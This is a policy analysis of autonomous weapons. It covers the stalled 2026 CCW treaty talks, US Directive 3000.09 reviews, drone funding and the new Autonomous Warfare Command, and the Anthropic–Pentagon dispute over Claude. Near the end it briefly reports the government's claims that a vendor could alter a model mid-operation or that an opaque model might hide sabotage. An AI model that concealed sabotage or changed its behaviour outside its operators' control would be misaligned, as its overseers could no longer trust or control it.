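Supporters of a treaty answer that the people who wrote those rules assumed a person would be making the judgments. They can also point to the 1995 laser ban, which states found useful even though a general rule against unnecessary suffering already existed. Even the delegate of the United States, which prefers voluntary guidelines to new prohibitions, said that the experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies to these weapons and when a modified system needs a new review. If government lawyers cannot settle those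 questions after a decade, an officer in the field can hardly be expected to know the answers. The same uncertainty is also a reason to be cautious about writing permanent rules now.

Military necessity is the hardest argument for a treaty's supporters to answer. Some attacks arrive too fast for people to respond, and jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. A government at war will not readily give up a weapon its enemy keeps. India, which is not at war but has two nuclear-armed rivals on its borders, told the meeting that states "inhabit different security realities" and warned against stigmatising the technology. Russia claims autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians.

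The two-tier approach partly responds to this, since it would keep missile defences and many attacks on military equipment legal. Supporters also argue that a speed advantage disappears once both sides have it, leaving them with a faster war that is harder to stop. That is a good reason for rivals to restrain themselves together, but not alone. A state would also struggle to check whether its rival was complying, since inspecting a drone may not show whether it needs an operator's approval.

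### The proposal before the conference

By September 2026, more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to a briefing from Stop Killer Robots (2026). The figure had been 42 a year earlier.

In October seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower plan, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol at the end. Schialer's text became the main proposal, and in November a clear majority backed it. About a dozen states supported the seven countries' one-year deadline.

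The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. According to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reports by Politico and NPR, Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and the other states continued the talks informally to get around its veto.

Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news service Jurist describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument, which is a weaker claim than the headline. Even so, 98 states would be a large majority if all of them were parties to the CCW, though a majority is not enough to carry a decision there.

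### The last night

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the wording of the mandate through the final two days. By Thursday evening, the main parts of Schialer's proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text that is not agreed. Someone had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". Another change would have made the new document mostly clarify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

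The text then changed as follows:

- On Friday afternoon, delegates saw a proposal to negotiate a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed to know what this was, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached.
- During the evening and night it became a plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the same without the presumption.
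- At about 2:00 on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Negotiators announced the deal an hour later. According to Jurist, the draft final document gives the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group will recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties will decide once the drafting is finished, and will again need consensus.

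Several states that wanted a treaty softened their positions in the last hours of the talks. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they were afraid of leaving with nothing. A state that blocks agreement early and holds out until four in the morning can rely on that fear.

### Who blocked what

Reports of the conference differ on which states were to blame. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying the Guardian, focuses on Russia. A Swissinfo summary reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) names the United States among the opponents, and the Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* adds Israel. These states differed in their aims and methods.

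Russia did the most to obstruct the conference. It blocked the agenda, and on the last night it refused to accept the word "negotiate". Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Russia does want the subject to stay in the CCW, where it has a veto and which it called the best possible platform.

The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. In September it had asked for a mandate of several years, more meetings, specialist subgroups, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. Løvold says the United States and Russia both gradually weakened the text, but attributes the objections on the final night to Russia. American diplomats may not have needed to veto a binding mandate themselves, because Russia was certain to do so.

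**China's** position is harder to classify. In September it supported developing rules within the CCW and hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate" negotiated by consensus. It has said for years that it could accept a ban on some autonomous weapons. But a 2022 Chinese working paper described the unacceptable kind as lethal, wholly outside human control, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a legally binding ban on it could still leave China free to build nearly everything it might plan to use.

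**Israel** said in September that the group's text did not prejudge the nature of any outcome and that it was ready for further discussion. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Israel, the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey resisted binding rules. In October, Israel voted at the UN General Assembly against negotiations. The published accounts do not link it to any particular deletion on the last night.

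European states were also divided. France wanted a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany wanted an "international instrument". So the conference might not have agreed on a fully binding protocol even without Russia and the United States.

### Step forward or delay?

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the result "a significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years.

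The mandates the parties have given over time are worth comparing. The wording for 2021 comes from a conference document in United Nations (2022).

| Year of decision | What the parties agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | "discuss the questions" these weapons raise |
| 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

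The Swiss are right that there has been progress, since the experts must now draft an instrument, which they have never had to do before. But the verb that Russia accepted was already in the 2021 mandate, which led to no rules. The critics are also right that any single state can still prevent a binding result in 2028. On balance the critics seem closer to the truth, because states postponed the question they had mainly been arguing about, which was whether the rules would be binding. If the group produces a detailed text, though, supporters could take it to another forum.

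### The General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so one state cannot block a resolution. It has adopted one on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW's parties to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiations", and 156 states backed it in the First Committee. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in that committee for a firmer text calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Five voted against (the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel) and nine abstained.

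The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but changed sides under President Trump. That change may matter more than the size of the majority, which has been large from the start.

The figures of 163 and 98 measure different things. A government could vote for "an instrument" in New York and still resist a binding one in Geneva, because an instrument can be voluntary. Assembly resolutions also cannot compel the CCW to act, as the CCW showed three weeks later.

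But the Assembly can start its own negotiations. In March 2013 Iran, Syria and North Korea blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days. The Assembly also launched the talks that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. States might adopt an autonomous weapons treaty fairly quickly this way, but those with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out of it, as the nuclear powers did with the nuclear ban.

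### The REAIM summits

A group of governments has also tried voluntary commitments, through summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first in The Hague in February 2023. The summits include companies and researchers, and cover all military uses of AI, from logistics to targeting. The Hague summit ended with a general call for responsible use, which both the United States and China endorsed.

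About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

Voluntary commitments are meant to attract states that would refuse a treaty, but the record of these summits suggests that they do so only while they are vague. They can still be useful to the states that sign, since armed forces can compare how they test and supervise their systems without first agreeing on what the law should be. But they are a poor substitute for a treaty if the aim is to restrain the leading military powers.

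### The landmine model

Campaigners have a successful precedent for negotiating outside the CCW. In 1996 its parties agreed on weak limits on landmines. Canada then invited every willing state to negotiate a complete ban, and a little over a year later, in December 1997, 122 of them signed one in Ottawa. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the trade in anti-personnel mines nearly ended and many armies destroyed their stocks. A similar process led by Norway produced a treaty on cluster munitions in 2008.

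Løvold concludes that states which are serious about rules on AI weapons must now pursue them elsewhere. Belgium, one of the seven, had warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW. Panama raised another option within the convention in September. Under Article 8, a majority of parties can call a special conference to consider a new protocol, but adopting it would still require consensus.

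The landmine treaty is an imperfect model for one on autonomous weapons. Inspectors can count mines and watch soldiers destroy them, but autonomous weapons are hard to count because a software update can turn a supervised drone into an unsupervised one. By the 1990s mines had also maimed civilians in dozens of countries, and the cause of their injuries was obvious, whereas someone hit by a drone usually cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target. The Ottawa process also succeeded partly because many generals thought they could do without mines, while armed forces now think they cannot do without autonomy.

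The ban on anti-personnel mines has weakened. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, decided to leave it because they wanted mines for their own defence. Members of an autonomous weapons treaty that didn't include Russia would face the same pressure to leave.

The treaty could still influence states that never joined. Companies that sell to members would have reason to build human control into their weapons, and allied armies would need to agree on which weapons they could use together. The treaty would also define what "meaningful human control" requires, at least for some states, which the CCW has not managed in more than a decade. Supporters will have to decide whether such a treaty is worth more than keeping Russia and the United States in the talks until 2028.

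## How armed forces approve, buy and use autonomous weapons

Until states agree on a treaty, national rules determine which autonomous weapons an army may build and use. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires certain autonomous weapons to pass two reviews by senior officials and exempts many others. People often misunderstand the directive, thinking that it bans autonomous weapons or always requires a human in the loop.

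### One weapon's path through Directive 3000.09

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that searches 20 square kilometres for mobile missile launchers and dives at the first one its software recognises. An operator chooses the area and the type of target but not the particular launcher, so the drone is an autonomous weapon.

The Department of Defense excluded some equally autonomous systems from the directive, including mines and cyber capabilities. The cyber exclusion looks odd in 2026. Software that picked enemy networks and disabled them by itself would not need approval under the directive, although other rules might apply.

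The Army would next check whether the drone is exempt from senior review. Four kinds of weapon are:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend an occupied base or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects.
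- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some jammers.

A ship's missile defence gun is exempt from review, but an automatic gun that fires at people who approach a base is not. The Army could not avoid review by adding a mode in which an operator selects each launcher, because a weapon that can also operate autonomously still needs approval.

The launcher-hunting drone therefore has to pass both reviews, one before formal development that mostly covers designs and plans, and one before fielding that covers results.

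| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Training and demonstrations show that operators can exercise it |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests cover realistic conditions, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
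| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

At the development review, officials also check that the drone will complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. In practice the Army would probably program a boundary and a time limit into the drone.

Testers have to try the weapon against an enemy who adapts, here perhaps by using decoys and camouflage nets and parking launchers among civilian lorries. They also look for behaviour nobody anticipated. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". The directive gives no figure for these levels, but it adds that meeting them does not mean never engaging targets.

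The directive defines fielding as operational use, not tests, exercises or experiments. The Army could therefore fly prototypes in exercises before the second review. It could also do much early design work before the first review, because formal development begins only after a preliminary design review.

Approval covers the weapon as officials reviewed it. If the Army later retrained the software to find radar vans, or wanted to use the drone in cities, it would have to repeat both reviews if the change were substantial. The directive does not say how large a change must be to count as substantial. That may be the most important question in the procedure for a weapon whose makers update its software every few weeks. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon advises on it.

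In cases of "urgent military need", any of the senior reviewers can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior reviews. On a plain reading, the waiver leaves in place the separate requirements for testing, legal review and human judgment. Congress is at least aware of the waiver, since LawAI, a legal research group, lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among the notable AI provisions of the 2026 defence act.

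Nothing in this sequence requires a person to confirm the launcher before the drone strikes it, and the directive does not prohibit the drone if the officials approve it. Just Security thinks that on a natural reading of the directive, the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. That goes further than the text, which covers how weapons get approval but does not list the weapons that have it. Just Security also found no reports that the military had deployed such weapons, and no direct statement from the Pentagon that it had not.

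### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The directive does not define its central phrase. According to Just Security, the US mission to the UN said in 2016 that this vagueness was deliberate, so that the standard could vary with the situation.

The directive gives the phrase some practical content. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show what the weapon is doing, and operators must have clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. Their service must also certify that they have been trained to exercise judgment. Most of this happens before anyone launches the weapon, so a drone that attacks without an operator's approval can still meet the standard.

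The drawback is that the standard's strictness depends on the three officials who apply it. Two groups of reviewers could both read the directive correctly and still reach opposite decisions about the launcher-hunting drone. The Pentagon publishes the directive but not the decisions made under it, so outsiders can't learn from past cases what "appropriate" has meant.

### The order to rewrite it

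The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (NSPM-11) gave the defence secretary 90 days from 5 June 2026 to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". It also replaced the Biden administration's broader approach to AI by rescinding an October 2024 national security memorandum, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

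NSPM-11 has two aims that could conflict. One is to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The other, according to the White House, is for systems in the field to be "robust, steerable, controllable", with clear lines of accountability. Whoever rewrites the directive will decide whether a six-month test is an unnecessary barrier or the way to find out if a weapon is controllable.

The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no updated directive appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new version and kept it internal. That would be a change from 2023, when it cleared the directive for public release. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best public guide to American policy, though it may no longer be accurate.

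There are good arguments for revising the directive. CSIS wants it to cover targeting software as well as drones and missiles. Just Security calls only for tighter definitions, partly because contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. Scale AI, for example, promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out operations in several steps, and it is unclear how the directive would classify these agents.

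CSIS also wants the United States to experiment faster. Its wider definition would help with accountability, but it would slow reviews by sending more systems to the same busy officials. That delay may be justified for software that could direct a whole battle. The directive already lets the armed forces experiment before the fielding review, so the need to experiment is a weak reason to loosen it.

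### Senator Gallego's questions

Ruben Gallego, a senator from Arizona, worried that the update would go too far. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth written a week after NSPM-11, he asked how the Pentagon would protect its own troops if it compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). An autonomous weapon could mistake an American vehicle for an enemy one. Gallego also asked about software that only recommends targets, since a bad recommendation can lead to friendly fire too.

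Gallego argued in the letter that if an American drone killed civilians in a country that hosts US forces, the host government might close its bases or airspace to them. An adversary would therefore have a motive to cause such deaths by deceiving a drone's sensors. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk, whether it briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's main drone organisation, had anyone working on civilian harm.

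Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. His letter contains no evidence that testing will get shorter, and the 90-day limit applied to rewriting a policy, not to testing a weapon. But his concern gains support from the Pentagon's 2027 budget request, which would cut the department's operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Even if the rule requiring rigorous testing stayed the same, it would have much less effect with few people left to do the testing.

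### What the Senate proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee addressed some of the same concerns in June, in its draft of the 2027 defence act. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and told the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them. It also wanted to put the review process into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer remove it with a new directive.

The draft is more specific than the directive about what human judgment requires. According to the Arms Control Association, a weapon would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene in or end an attack, have a fail-safe for manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. Diplomats in Geneva had dropped a similar requirement for records from their text by September.

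These rules might be hard to apply to the launcher-hunting drone. Once jamming cuts its radio link, nobody can supervise it or take manual control. If the law requires a working link throughout the flight, it rules out the weapons that armed forces most want to be autonomous, but if limits set before launch are enough, it adds little to the directive. The committee would presumably have left the Pentagon's lawyers to decide which reading applies.

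The draft would also prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not prohibit using AI in choosing nuclear targets, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

The House Armed Services Committee had its own provision on updating policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the act, based on the Senate committee's draft and the bill the House passed in July. The June rules were part of a committee draft and will have no legal force unless the negotiated text keeps them and Congress passes it.

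### The $54.6 billion request

In late 2025, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) replaced Replicator, a programme to field cheap drones in large numbers. It started with $225.9 million. For 2027, the administration requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. That is nearly as large as the Army's entire budget for buying equipment, which is $61.3 billion in a Senate spending bill.

The administration was not certain to get this money. It had moved many defence priorities out of the annual budget and into one-time spending that Congress would have to approve separately, through a procedure called budget reconciliation. Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’* that senators who write the spending bills doubted in June that Congress would pass another reconciliation bill for defence.

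The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also objects to the use of one-time reconciliation money. Companies are more likely to build factories if they can count on orders every year. One-time money also gets spent slowly. Almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation act, the Pentagon had committed only half of the act's defence funds.

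In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed much less than the administration had requested. According to the committee's *Defense, 2027*, the draft bill adds $3 billion for DAWG to move more of the drone work into the regular budget. The bill has $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, spread across the armed services. Even if DAWG received all of it, that would be about 11 percent of the $54.6 billion requested, and most of the plan would still depend on other funding. The committee's summary also gets DAWG's name wrong, calling it the "Defense Autonomous Working Group", which suggests the committee may not know the group well.

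This was still a committee's draft, and Congress had not approved anything close to the request. Even if it approved the full $54.6 billion, not all of the money would buy autonomous weapons as the directive defines them. CSIS says the United States is buying drones quickly but lacks common software to coordinate them, and most drones today need a continuous link to an operator. A large part of any budget for "autonomous warfare" would therefore buy drones that people fly.

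### A command for autonomous warfare

Plans for a command to use these weapons grew during 2026. In April, Hegseth told Congress that the Pentagon would soon announce a "sub-unified command", a headquarters within an existing command. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft provided for a full combatant command for robotic warfare under a four-star general, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026). The Arms Control Association described this as a requirement, but the committee's summary uses the word "permitting".

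*Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a direct-reporting manager for all uncrewed systems. On 30 September, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command.

The team setting it up is called Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army. (France went on to win the war, as Vincent notes.) Its chief executive is Owen West, a Marine Corps veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader. A memo that West and his deputy issued on 30 November set these dates:

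- By 4 December 2026, send guidance to the armed forces and tell the services to develop careers in robotics.
- By 31 December, consult Congress about the legal powers the command needs.
- By 7 January 2027, send the president a nominee for commander.
- By 1 October 2027, have the command ready to begin operations.

A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. Under the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass a law. That could get a headquarters running, but a commander who relied on delegated powers would be in a weak position in disputes with the Army, Navy and Air Force over money and equipment.

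Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which would presumably let it buy weapons as well as use them. Special Operations Command already has such powers, so Directive 3000.09 gives it the same duties as the armed services to test weapons, arrange legal reviews of them and submit them for approval. The directive was issued in 2023, before the new command existed, and does not mention it. Unless the Pentagon's update gives the command those duties too, the organisation most eager to use autonomous weapons would have less explicit responsibility for checking them than the armed services have.

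According to the memo, the command's mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" with industry and to win "the cost exchange" by making the enemy spend more on each engagement. This is a sensible lesson from recent wars. The mission as Vincent quotes it does not mention human judgment, though one would not expect to find the safeguards in a mission statement.

### What the battlefield shows

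Claims that an autonomous weapon has already killed somebody often rest on evidence that the weapon could have done so. A recovered drone may contain a camera and a computer able to recognise a tank, but these do not show whether an operator selected the tank it hit. An investigator would need the drone's records, its radio traffic or its crew's testimony to find out, and armies at war rarely share any of these.

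The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has been used in combat comes from a 2021 UN report on Libya's civil war. It described Libyan government forces using the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters in 2020. The drones reportedly did not need a data link to an operator, which led some analysts to call them fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. STM has an interest in denying the claim, but the ability to operate without a data link does not prove the analysts right, because a drone that has lost contact may still be attacking a target its operator chose. The case is good evidence that a drone with some ability to attack alone was in use, but it does not prove that one of them picked a target and struck it.

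In Ukraine, the strongest candidate for a weapon that has chosen its own targets is Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous after it appeared in February 2025. According to Just Security, it can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator, even when jamming blocks radio control. Ukraine has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as reckless, but it has better access to their wreckage than anyone else outside Russia. The evidence that the V2U can choose its own targets is stronger than the evidence that it has, because neither CSIS nor Just Security describes a particular strike in which it demonstrably did so.

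In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukrainian operators flew small drones against airfields deep inside Russia. The drones could correct their course if they lost the signal, identify and rank targets with computer vision, and detonate by themselves on impact. But the operators picked the final targets on their screens, so the operation was semi-autonomous under the American definition.

Large numbers of drones are also weak evidence of autonomy. CSIS counts roughly 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 missiles in Russia's attacks on Ukrainian cities during October 2025. A basic Shahed flies to coordinates that a person entered before launch and, like an old cruise missile, does not select its own target.

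Public evidence of how AI was used in the 2026 Iran war mainly concerns planning. Just Security mentions the war briefly to illustrate that AI is "already automating or advising on" steps before and after a weapon fires, but it does not report a weapon that attacked on its own. The war also gave supporters of drones an argument about risk to people. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April, the effort to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, according to CSIS. This is a strong reason to send machines on dangerous missions but a weaker reason to let them choose targets, since a remotely piloted aircraft would also have had no crew to rescue.

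### AI that only recommends targets

Software that recommends targets can affect more strikes than any single autonomous weapon, yet it gets less scrutiny under Directive 3000.09. A weapon system counts as semi-autonomous if an operator decides what to attack, even if the system finds potential targets, points them out to the operator and ranks those the operator has selected. Semi-autonomous systems need testing and legal review but not the approval of senior officials. The directive doesn't apply to software that is not part of a weapon system, so a planning tool used by a headquarters may fall outside it.

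The most important American example is the Maven Smart System. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a formal programme in March 2026, which gives it a more secure place in the Pentagon's plans. CSIS says that Maven is in use, unlike several more ambitious projects, but that it cannot yet plan missions and direct thousands of drones at once. Maven would meet CSIS's proposed test for an autonomous weapon if the Pentagon added that ability and let the software act without approval.

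Until then a person decides, but the quality of the decision depends on how much time and information that person has. An officer who receives 120 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has four minutes for each, which may be enough to confirm that an isolated target is a radar but is probably not enough to find out who lives in a house. If the software has been right a hundred times that week, the officer also has little reason to doubt it the next time. This arrangement formally keeps a human in the loop for every strike, but the operator of the launcher-hunting drone, which has no human in the loop, may have spent longer thinking about what it could hit.

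This does not make recommendations worse than autonomous attacks, because an officer can ask for more pictures, wait or refuse, while a drone that has lost its link cannot consult anyone. Software may also notice a school that a tired analyst would have missed. But an army can truthfully report that humans approve every target even when the approvals have become a formality. Records of how long officers took, and how often they rejected a recommendation, would show whether that was happening. The Senate committee's proposal for records covers only the weapon's data and logic, and an investigator would also want to know how officers made their decisions.

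### How Ukraine, Russia and China differ

In the American system, officials must approve a weapon before it reaches the troops, while Ukraine's system has grown out of the needs of soldiers at the front. Delta, the software that coordinates Ukraine's drones, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew to help soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them. It gained functions as units asked for them, and now has to handle about 400 types of drone. US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll praised it to senators for connecting every drone, sensor and weapon in a single network.

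CSIS treats Ukraine as a model for the United States. The comparison supports CSIS's case for better software and for listening to soldiers. It is much weaker evidence about removing people from the decision to attack, because in a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike a commander still makes that decision and each drone has a pilot. Ukraine is also defending itself against an invasion, so it may accept less reliable weapons than an army with time to test them would.

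Russia has developed its battlefield software in a similar way. It has largely shelved a centralised command system after 20 years of work, in favour of tools that drone units and civilian volunteers built for immediate use. CSIS says that Russia develops the V2U "unburdened by the ethical or regulatory limits the West has". That may well be true in practice. Russia's official position in Geneva is that each state may choose its own form of human control, which would allow almost any approval procedure or none.

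China is the hardest of the three to assess because it does not appear to have published anything comparable to Directive 3000.09, and its armed forces have not fought a major war in decades. American officials who cite Chinese competition as a reason to approve weapons faster may be right about what China is building, but they have shown the public very little about how China decides to use those weapons.

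## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US armed forces buy their frontier models from companies, which can attach conditions to the sale. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans, and in March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on whether the Pentagon could do so.

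### The contract and its two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the office now called the Super Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

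Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for the public. The military terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but always ruled out the two uses. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memo requiring every Pentagon contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use". In the same memo, he told the department to accept the risks of "imperfect alignment".

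Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits. On weapons, he said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could be so grave. A more reliable model could change that judgment. On surveillance, he objected to the law itself, which Congress wrote before AI changed what an agency could do with its data. For instance, an agency that kept a promise to obey the law could still buy location records and have Claude combine them with other data into a profile of almost anyone.

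Two incidents added to the Pentagon's distrust. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links the executive's question to press reports that the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

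The complaint about the phone call is more serious, because an officer with minutes to act cannot wait for a software company to answer. But the call would have been necessary only for uses that the contract otherwise prohibited.

### The ultimatum

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to drop its limits on Claude's use. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or possibly to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The second threat, which treats Claude as essential, is hard to reconcile with the first, which treats it as too dangerous to use.

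Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, that would bar an aircraft maker that supplies the military from using Claude even for unrelated work such as payroll.

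The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. Michael's memo of 2 March had called the company an unacceptable threat to national security, but on the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the contract to say, "I think we are very close here."

### What the designation is for

Congress created supply-chain designations for dangers such as a foreign intelligence service hiding malicious code in a router that the Pentagon is about to buy. The designation was meant to let officials exclude the supplier without the usual procedure for barring a contractor. It typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

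Hegseth used two laws at once, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252, from 2010 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions to it or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
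| What officials can do | Exclude the supplier from national security systems | Bar contracts with the supplier and subcontracts that use it |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Judge ruled for Anthropic, 27 August | Judges ruled for the Pentagon 2-1, 25 September |

Under both laws, officials must first determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

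A designated company loses its own sales to the Pentagon, and contractors have to remove its technology from the products they supply. Customers with no military business may also start to worry. More than 100 companies asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. Nobody could test this estimate, because a court suspended most of the measures within a month.

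### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government on nearly every claim in August. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. But she found that officials had violated the First Amendment by going much further to punish Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that they had violated the company's right to due process by acting before it could respond.

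Much of her evidence came from the officials themselves. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in a four-page memo, the government's entire written case, that the risk had grown as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public, although the two limits had been in the company's terms all along.

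The government replied that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused quietly. The timing fits either side's explanation. Amodei had advocated AI safety for years and the punishment came only after the refusal, which gives the government some support, but the punishment also came one day after his public statement. The wording of the posts and the memo is better evidence, and it favours Anthropic.

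The government's technical case was weaker still. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic presented evidence that a delivered model does not change, that the company cannot access it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Government lawyers did not contest this. They argued that a future version might contain hidden sabotage, but conceded that this risk was no greater for Claude than for any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

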